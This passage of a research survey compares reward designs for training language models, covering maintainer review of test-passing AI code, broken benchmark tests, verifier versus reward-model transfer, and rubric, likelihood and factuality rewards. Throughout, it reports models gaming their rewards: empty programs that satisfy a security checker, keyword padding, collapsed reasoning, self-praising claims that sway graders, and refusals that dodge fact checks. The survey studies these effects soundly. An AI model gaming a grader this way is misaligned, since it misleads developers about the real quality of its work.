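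The results in *e3* come from smaller models and budgets of up to 32k tokens on competition problems, so it is unclear whether the joint curriculum would protect a model like Qwen3.5-4B, whose answers to hard problems naturally take tens of thousands of tokens. This could be tested directly by training Qwen3.5-4B with the curriculum, starting from problems it can finish in 8k tokens, and comparing it with the original model at budgets of 64k tokens and beyond.

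## Passing automated tests, and being accepted by the people who maintain the code

Programming suits verifiable rewards well because a program's tests give a pass or fail result without anyone reading the code. But the people who maintain the program have to read it, and their standards go beyond the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review changes written by AI. The maintainers accepted far fewer changes than had passed the tests, and the difference still averaged 24 percentage points after METR corrected for the reviewers' inconsistency.

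### What the tests check

A coding agent usually gets an issue (a bug report or feature request) and a copy of the project's code, then edits the files and submits the result. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 Python projects, then runs two sets of tests that the agent can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other already passes and should still pass, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

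Test results can also serve as a reward. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), running the code gives the most faithful reward wherever tests exist and takes relatively few resources. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward of 1 for passing all tests and 0 otherwise as a standard recipe for training software agents. With this reward, GRPO gives a tidy fix and a tangled one the same advantage if both pass.

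Automated tests don't check whether the next person can understand the code, or whether it follows the project's conventions and is documented. They also miss damage to any code they don't cover. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example from a C++ project in *Introducing FrontierCode*. The task was to send every warning through a new function, LOG_WARNING. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line of multi-line warnings and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. The result on screen is the same for now, but if somebody later makes LOG_WARNING write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will end up there.

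### Maintainers in place of tests

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, proposed code changes that a maintainer can merge or send back. The requests addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified and were written by GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The main comparison counts a request as accepted only if it passed the tests and the maintainer would have merged it.

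METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the code. The projects' usual automatic checks were unavailable, so METR told the maintainers the code had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This made the review more lenient toward the agents than a real one would be.

### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

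Maintainers can disagree about whether a change is good enough, so a rejection doesn't prove that the code is unacceptable. To measure this disagreement, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge a model's solutions to 34% of the issues, its corrected score is 34% / 0.68, or 50%. The test scores need no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

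This correction reduced the average gap from 34.9 to 24.2 points. If T is the average test score and M is the average acceptance rate, then T − M = 34.9 and T − M/0.68 = 24.2, so T is about 57.6 and M is about 22.7.

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 57.6 | 22.7 | 34.9 |
| After correction | 57.6 | 33.4 | 24.2 |

After correction, the maintainers would have merged 58% (33.4 / 57.6) of the pull requests that passed the tests. METR says that roughly half would not be merged, but these averages imply about 42%.

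The correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code. The 68% is also a rough estimate because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be 16 points at 55% and 30 points at 81%, and it would disappear only if maintainers accepted just 39% of the human patches. Reviewer noise alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap, although the gap's exact size is uncertain.

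The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest pull requests, so the larger gap there might reflect a strict reviewer as much as a demanding project.

METR also tried an easier standard, counting any test-passing pull request that the maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches reached 80%. The models still scored only about half as high on this standard as on the automated tests, so minor objections to nearly finished patches can't explain most of the gap.

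### Why maintainers rejected working code

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting code: it was of poor quality (for example, verbose or at odds with the project's standards), it broke other code, or it failed to solve the issue despite passing the tests. The last two are bugs that the tests missed, and more thorough tests could catch them.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting pull requests varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more requests that hadn't actually fixed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Although GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had similar numbers of test-passing requests (61 and 63), METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

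An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, gives more detail on what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, and passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR's own researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the 1.3 hours the tasks had taken human developers. Four requests are very little evidence, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have unusually high standards, so the same code might have been good enough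 elsewhere.

### A first draft compared with a finished patch

In METR's 2026 study, the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The human patches in the baseline were also the versions that the projects had merged. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The gap therefore measures how far an unattended first draft falls short, and the study doesn't show how much of it one round of review would close.

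The models are also old now. The rate at which maintainers accepted the code rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference is not statistically significant among models that led the benchmark when they were released.

FrontierCode, the benchmark with the LOG_WARNING task, is more recent. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built it with maintainers of 36 projects, who listed the requirements a change must meet before they would merge it. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Code that doesn't work and working code that a maintainer would reject both lower these scores, so they don't show how much of the shortfall is due to poor quality.

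Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, ran newer models on the same benchmark and reported a quality penalty of 1 to 8 points for the leading ones. This is much smaller than METR's gap, but a language model did the grading. FrontierCode's prompts also include each project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style, so the small penalty would fit METR's view that better instructions help. Security was a much larger problem. On another benchmark, SusVibes, the same models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points lower on the security tests than on the functional tests.

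Agents look better in data from real projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 37,623 pull requests from agents and people between December 2024 and July 2025. Projects later reverted 6.1% of those written by OpenAI's Codex, about half the human rate. However, developers choose which tasks to give an agent and may pick the easy ones. A merge can also involve little scrutiny. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) found that people typically merged requests from Codex and Cursor with minimal discussion.

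### Tests that reject correct code

Automated scores can also be too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem. In 59.4% of the problems, they found faults in the tests or the description serious enough to make the problem extremely difficult or impossible to solve as scored.

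In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function named get_annotation, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond those in the issue. One issue describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two.

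OpenAI audited only problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, and there may be more among the unaudited problems.

These faults matter for METR's result because it assumes that maintainers would reject every patch the tests reject. METR checked 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR didn't choose these patches at random, and with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. At that rate, the corrected gap would shrink to about half its size.

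OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from some of the problems, so those problems must have been in the model's training data. Models that had seen a problem were more likely to pass its tests, so the benchmark could also overstate their ability.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents with a final human check gave 27.4%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. Some of these faults can raise scores instead of lowering them. In 9.4% of tasks, the human reviewers picked tests that accept incomplete fixes as the main fault.

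The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must be passing some of the broken ones, amounting to at least a tenth of all tasks. Weak tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements and familiarity with the original fix could all contribute to these passes.

Similar faults in a training collection would distort the reward. A correct fix would get no reward if its function name differed from the one the tests call, and GRPO would make the model less likely to produce that fix whenever another rollout in the group passed. An incomplete fix that passed because of gaps in the tests would get the same reward as a complete one.

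### Does training on tests cause the gap?

METR compared two ways of scoring finished models and has no scores from before RFT, so its results don't measure the mismatch gap. The data are consistent with RFT raising acceptance by less than it raised test scores, raising both equally from a starting model that already wrote code maintainers disliked, or making the code worse.

In its 2025 study, METR suggested, as an expectation rather than a finding, that the popularity of RLVR might make models better at tasks a program can score than at other tasks. The 2026 study doesn't attribute the gap to RFT. The agents had only one attempt and no instructions about project standards, which could explain much of the gap.

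No published study appears to have had maintainers review code from one model before and after RFT. Some research shows that reinforcement learning can make answers longer and lead models to exploit tests. But Kadam reviewed 628 studies on improving the quality of AI-written code and found none that measured either of these as an effect on code quality.

Before-and-after comparisons exist for test scores. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) raised an agent's success rate on 270 SWE-bench Verified issues from 31.9% to 35.2% with supervised fine-tuning, and then to 43.0% with reinforcement learning. They counted a repair as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests, so the share a maintainer would accept might be higher or lower.

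The closest evidence on cause comes from experiments that change only the reward. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward based only on tests with one that also used a program to check for security flaws. With tests alone, the model did well on correctness but notably worse on security. In *RLPF* (2026), 36.6% of the correct programs were no faster than a baseline after training on tests alone, compared with 15.0% when the reward included speed. These comparisons show that models do worse on a quality after RFT if the reward left it out than if the reward included it. They don't show that RFT makes models worse on that quality than they were before training, and neither experiment used human reviewers.

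### Adding quality to the reward

Rewarding quality alone fails badly. In an early experiment by Yao and colleagues, the model learned to write empty programs and comments, which contain no security flaws. They therefore combined two rewards:

$$r=\alpha\,r_{\text{quality}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{function}}$$

Here r_quality is 1 if the checking program finds no flaws and 0 otherwise, and r_function is the share of tests passed. With α = 0.5, a program that passes every test but has one flaw earns 0.5. A program that runs and has no detected flaws but fails every test also earns 0.5, although no maintainer would want it.

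A model can also learn to satisfy the checking program without writing code that people rate as better. Kadam trained two of Google's Gemma models with a reward that combined tests and code-analysis tools. With four model calls per task, the trained models produced code in which the tools found fewer maintainability problems than in the best of four answers from the original models. But two human raters scored the trained models' code only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, well within the margin of error of 0.26.

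Another option is to have a language model judge the code. *Orchard* (2026) includes such a judge's ratings in its reward. The judge rates whether a fix is small and addresses the root cause, and how well the agent tested its own work. The ratings rose during training, but the agent was being trained to raise them, so an independent reviewer would have to confirm that the work improved.

Some of what maintainers want can be checked automatically. FrontierCode runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the fix can't detect the bug. It also checks which files the agent changed and how many lines it added. Developers could use these checks as rewards without a judge, and the checks would cover two of the complaints in METR's studies, inadequate tests and needless code. A person, or a model trained on people's preferences, would still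 have to judge whether the code is readable and well designed.

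## Rewarding a checkable answer, and the quality of open-ended replies

Many chatbot requests have neither tests to pass nor a reference answer. A request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, for example, has many good replies and many poor ones. Developers can score such replies with a reward model, or they can train on checkable problems and hope that the improvement carries over. In a controlled comparison, a small model trained only on competition mathematics became much better at conversation, but it was still far worse than the same model trained on chat requests with a reward model.

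### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Developers who replace a verifier with a reward model usually change the prompts too, so it is hard to tell which change affected the results. Yin, Fu and colleagues varied the prompts and the type of reward separately in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pre-trained model without instruction tuning, and used 5,000 prompts, the same PPO settings and no KL penalty.

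The prompts were competition problems, questions from many fields (mostly science and engineering), or chat requests. The first two kinds have reference answers, and some runs used a rule or a small verifier model to check the final answer against them. Other runs used a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Chat requests have no reference answers, so no run could use a verifier with them.

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare replies to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and adjusts the win rate for length. Arena-Hard uses the same method with 500 other requests and an older GPT-4, but does not adjust for length.

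| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many fields, verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many fields, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The MATH500 scores after training are too close to rank, since each has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Only 4.4% of the chat requests concerned mathematics or statistics, yet training on them raised MATH500 scores about as much as training on competition problems. The model trained with the verifier scored slightly higher on the harder AIME problems, at 14.3% against 11.7%.

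Conversational performance depended much more on the training. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the training prompts were mathematics problems, and 12.7 when they were questions from many fields. The difference makes sense, because two correct solutions to a competition problem differ less in helpfulness than two explanations of an economic concept. With the reward model fixed, switching the training prompts from mathematics problems to chat requests added another 26.9 points.

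In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the verifier alone raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 to 31 points, and only the improvement beyond that needed a reward model. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that gains in open-ended conversation require a reward model. Training on more checkable questions doesn't seem to replace the reward model. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with the same verifier model on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3%.

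Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, found similar transfer in Qwen2.5-3B-Base. Training with a verifier on 10,000 mathematics problems raised the model's average score on five open-ended tests from 9.6 to 22.6. Random rewards on open-ended prompts raised it only to 11.0, so not just any training run would produce the transfer.

### How much of the transfer is learning to reply at all

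A model that has only been pre-trained converses poorly for basic reasons, such as failing to stop once it has answered. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the Qwen base model's replies ran to the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after training on mathematics with a verifier. Training on mathematics can teach a model to answer a question and then stop, which is useful in any conversation.

The timing fits this explanation. After one pass through the mathematics prompts, the model scored 3.0% on AlpacaEval and 7.3% on HumanEval, a programming test. After five passes it scored 27.2% and 81.1%, and the next ten passes added less than three points to either score. Yin and colleagues attribute the earliest scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format.

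They repeated some of the runs with two other models. The last column of the table, calculated from their AlpacaEval scores, gives the gain from mathematics with a verifier as a share of the gain from chat with the reward model.

| Starting model | Before | Mathematics, verifier | Chat, reward model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
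| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 17% |

The Llama model had already been instruction-tuned, and training with the verifier hardly improved its conversation. On Arena-Hard it gained 1.2 points with the verifier, compared with 19.9 with chat requests and the reward model. It also gained only 3.2 points on MATH500, so there was less improvement to transfer. One model is not enough for a firm conclusion, but a developer whose model can already hold a conversation shouldn't count on mathematics training to improve it. Rewarding only checkable constraints lowered the AlpacaEval score of a model that had been through preference training.

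Yin and colleagues argue that the gains in mathematics reflect better reasoning rather than better formatting. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while correct but badly formatted answers were rare throughout. But they counted endless repetition and similar breakdowns as reasoning errors, so part of the fall may come from the model writing more orderly text.

### Using both rewards on one model

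Most developers want both skills. The next table shows runs that used an equal mix of the two kinds of prompt, and runs that used one kind after the other.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics with verifier, chat with reward model | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Many fields with verifier, chat with reward model | 77.6 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
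| Mathematics with verifier, then chat | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Many fields with verifier, then chat | 80.0 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, then many fields with verifier | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

When the reward model scored everything, replacing half the chat requests with mathematics problems kept most of the improvement in conversation and didn't lower the MATH500 score. Scoring the mathematics half with a verifier instead raised MATH500 by 2.4 points and lowered AlpacaEval by 7.5. When the researchers repeated the run that used the reward model for both halves, the two scores changed by 2.0 and 1.5 points, so only the AlpacaEval difference clearly exceeds the variation between runs.

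The sequential runs had twice the training, which may explain why one of them has the highest MATH500 score. The most worrying result is the fall on AlpacaEval from 61.2% to 52.2% when mathematics training followed chat training. The Arena-Hard score did not fall, though, and the 61.2% may be unusually high. The AlpacaEval score had been 45.1% after ten of the fifteen passes, and runs with two smaller reward models scored about 54% while doing slightly better on Arena-Hard.

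Jiang and colleagues also found that the two kinds of training can be combined. A model trained on half mathematics, scored by a verifier, and half open-ended prompts, scored with their own reward, averaged 51.9 on six mathematics tests, the same as a model trained on mathematics alone. Its open-ended average was 30.7, compared with 31.1 for a model trained on open-ended prompts alone.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation

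If training on chat requests improves mathematics, reinforcement learning may generalise well. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made this claim in the title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). They tested trained models on changed versions of a card game and a navigation task.

The supervised baselines in *Where and What to Reward?* seem to strongly support the claim. Imitating 5,000 worked mathematics solutions lowered the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 65.8%. Imitating 5,000 conversations lowered it to 46.2%, and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 2.6% and the Arena-Hard score from 26.5% to 12.6%.

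These results are too poor to reflect generalisation, because a model that gets worse at conversation after imitating conversations has a problem with its examples or its training settings. The model trained on mathematics solutions also scored 10.1% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. The supervised runs used different prompts from the reinforcement learning runs, and answers from another source, so we can't infer from them how imitation would have performed with the same material.

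Jiang and colleagues ran a fairer comparison. They used GPT-4o-mini's answers to open-ended prompts both as examples to imitate and as the source of the reward in their method, RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards). The other tests in the table cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B-Base | Open-ended average | Average on other tests |
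|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 65.7 |
| Imitation, 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 68.8 |
| Imitation, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 66.6 |
| GRPO with a reward model, 10,000 prompts | 28.8 | 69.0 |
| GRPO with RLVRR, 10,000 prompts | 31.1 | 70.0 |

On the same 10,000 prompts, imitation achieved most of what reinforcement learning did, and it also improved the other skills. With the 7-billion-parameter model, imitation scored 77.5 on the other tests, compared with 77.1 for GRPO with the reward model. The benefit to other skills shrank when the model imitated ten times as many answers, which is some evidence that imitation generalises less well.

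Jiang and colleagues also tested directly for memorisation by comparing replies with the reference answers for 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 new ones. Similarity was 0.85 on training prompts and 0.76 on new ones after imitation, and 0.84 and 0.78 after RLVRR. Imitation tied the model slightly more closely to its training examples, but similarity to a reference answer is not a measure of quality. On matched data, reinforcement learning appears to have a real but modest advantage.

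### Whether the judge and the reward model share a taste

One language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged all the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard results from Yin and colleagues. If it favored the same kinds of responses as the reward model, training with the reward model would look better than it is. They therefore had a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rejudge three of the runs.

| Run | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2 | AlpacaEval 2, Gemini | Arena-Hard, Qwen2 | Arena-Hard, Gemini |
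|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Many fields, verifier | 35.1 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

The order stayed the same, but the chat run's lead over the mathematics run shrank from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. Both smaller leads are still well outside Gemini's margin of error of about two points. Gemini didn't judge the starting model, so its scores can't be used to confirm how much the verifier improved conversation.

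Longer answers are another possible explanation, since judges often prefer them. The median AlpacaEval reply was 729 tokens after chat training and about 440 after training with a verifier. But the run that used the reward model on mathematics prompts wrote even shorter replies, at 400 tokens, and still beat the verifier run on the same prompts. Arena-Hard has a style-controlled score, which removes the estimated effect of length and formatting. The chat run scored 77.0% on it and the mathematics run 62.8%, a lead only one point smaller than without style control.

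Style control can't remove a shared preference for a confident tone or for flattery. Swapping the reward model doesn't test for this either, because all three that Yin and colleagues used were trained on the same preference data. Asking people would be the obvious test, but nobody did this. Human ratings matter because, in the research on user simulators, an assistant that gained 20 points from model judges was no more popular with people than the untrained model. The runs also cover only small models giving single replies without extended reasoning.

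### The likelihood of a reference answer

If a good answer exists for each prompt, developers can do without a reward model and measure how strongly the model's reasoning leads to that answer. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, take the model's reasoning z, replace its final answer with the reference y*, and average the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference:

$$r=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t}\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t})-r_0\right)$$

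Here r₀ is the same average without reasoning. If the reference tokens have an average probability of 0.4 without reasoning and 0.7 with it, the reward is 0.3.

Averaging the token probabilities makes the reward less sensitive to a single unexpected word. Suppose the three tokens of a reference answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the probability of the whole answer by five but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55.

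RLPR raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven reasoning tests from 40.9 to 53.6, while the same kind of training with a rule-based verifier raised it to 52.6. The gap was larger with a Llama model, which averaged 42.3 with RLPR and 38.5 with the verifier. A rule often rejects a correct answer if the wording is unfamiliar, whereas RLPR gives some credit to reasoning that leads towards the correct answer.

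These tests mostly have short answers, so they show that RLPR works in more subjects, not that it works for essays or advice. Long replies are harder, probably because the reward formula doesn't include the final answer the model wrote, so two rollouts with the same reasoning and different answers get the same reward. This matters little when the answer is a number that follows from the reasoning, but it matters more in an open-ended reply, where most of the quality is in the answer itself.

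Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested such rewards on long answers. With an average-probability reward like RLPR's, a small Llama model's reasoning on mathematical proofs shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting. The model predicted the reference proofs about as well as one trained only to imitate them. A reward based on the probability of the whole reference mostly failed to teach anything, because that probability is practically zero for a long text. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.5, for example, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

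The easiest way to exploit a likelihood reward is therefore to stop reasoning. Before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability of the reference answer. This would explain why training initially shortens the reasoning, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse.

Their version leaves out r₀, which is the same for every rollout in a group and so cancels out when they are compared. r₀ matters only when reasoning makes the reference less likely and the clip sets the reward to zero. This may happen often with long answers, so the full RLPR method could behave differently. But Jiang and colleagues tried RLPR on open-ended prompts, and it scored 27.5, barely above the 26.7 from imitating the same references.

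### Keywords and style checks taken from a reference

RLVRR also needs a reference answer, but it scores the text the model wrote. Before training, a language model lists the key points of each reference answer and picks out the keywords for each point, which make up about 15% of the text. It also writes short programs that check features such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score.

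The content score depends on which keywords appear and in what order. For each key point, it divides the length of the longest sequence of keywords that the reply and the reference share, in the same order, by the number of keywords in whichever text has more. If the reference has the keywords A, B, C and D, a reply with A, C and D scores 3/4. A reply that goes through all four twice scores only 4/8, so the repetition halves its score.

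This detail was essential. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the reply, the model padded its answers to include them, and the open-ended average fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The full reward beat the reward model by 2.3 points and added less than 1% to the running time, compared with 8% for the reward model.

The reward can still miss errors in meaning. "Safe during pregnancy" and "not safe during pregnancy" could contain the same keywords, and a program that checks headings won't detect the difference. The reward also treats the reference as the right way to answer, although a request for travel advice can have several equally good replies with few words in common. Using three references per prompt instead of one helped by only 0.4 points.

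### Rubrics with a model as grader

A rubric lists weighted criteria for a good reply to a particular prompt. A language model decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share it gets right. If a reply meets a criterion worth 5, misses one worth 3 and avoids a fault with a weight of −2, it earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

The grader's mistakes become part of the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with two different graders. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the same replies with the same rubrics. Before training, the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of this panel on 76% to 83% of criteria, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

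Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training grader had just started to accept and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak grader, more than half of the late improvements in medicine were therefore probably not real. The rise in this share is a little ambiguous, since the grader's mistakes will make up more of the new credits once the model stops making real gains. A separate medical test, HealthBench, suggests that quality did suffer. The score peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain when the model was trained with the weak grader, but kept rising to 0.316 with the strong one.

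The graders made three kinds of mistake, about equally often. They accepted replies that met only part of a criterion, credited things a reply only implied, and accepted a related statement in place of the required one. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as often.

A stronger grader can't fix an incomplete rubric. Even when a model was trained with a stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the overall quality of the model from before training. The trained model's replies were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. All the weights in these rubrics were positive, so a reply could usually raise its score by adding another required point, and false or unnecessary additions rarely lowered it.

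Graders also have biases that no rubric mentions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of real quality, bias and random error, with biases towards long replies, flattery and replies containing claims of their own correctness. *OPD Before RL* (2026) gives an example of the last bias. A keyword search found replies containing claims that they were correct or satisfied the rubric, and a model regraded them with instructions not to reward such claims. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, though some of the drop may come from stricter grading in general.

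One inexpensive countermeasure, described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. Leaving out 30% to 50% worked best. A stronger judge rated the resulting models up to 3% higher on a hard version of HealthBench and up to 7% higher on a research test. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign that training should stop. They gave the model the rubric, had it write replies, and measured how much less likely it was to produce those replies without the rubric. This difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped rising, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training without needing a panel.

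### Fewer mistakes, and less information

For factual questions, the reward can depend on whether each statement is true. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model split each long answer into claims and check them against documents. The reward was 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for bad formatting and up to another 0.2 for being uninformative.

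This reward strongly favours short answers. If each claim has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with five claims is entirely right 59% of the time, and one with twenty only 12%. Cutting fifteen claims from the longer answer therefore gains 0.47 on average and loses at most 0.2.

The trained models did write less. The table below shows claims per answer for the version of Qwen3-4B that also had to summarise its reasoning for checking. The counts of correct and wrong claims are calculated from the reported accuracy.

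| Test | All claims | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Facts Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and detail, which was worse on some of the three tests than on others. On FactScore, where most of the original claims were false, the trained model made fewer claims and still got more of them right. On LongFact, where the original answers were already 90% accurate, the trained model dropped six correct claims to avoid two wrong ones, and many readers would have preferred the longer answer.

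Refusing is even safer, because a refusal makes no claims that could be false. The trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the FactScore questions, and the test counts each refusal as a fully correct answer. The share of fully correct answers rose from 5% to 44%, but if refusals account for 30 points of that, only about a fifth of the remaining answers had no errors.

The refusals may also depend on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts left that instruction out, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions, so varying the template had not taught it to refuse without the instruction.

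Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers informative. The first rewarded answers that a judge rated more informative than the original model's, but it hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge rated the shorter, more accurate answers higher. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. It made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests, which is unsurprising because false claims counted as much as true ones. A natural next experiment would be to reward only verified claims and subtract something for each false one.
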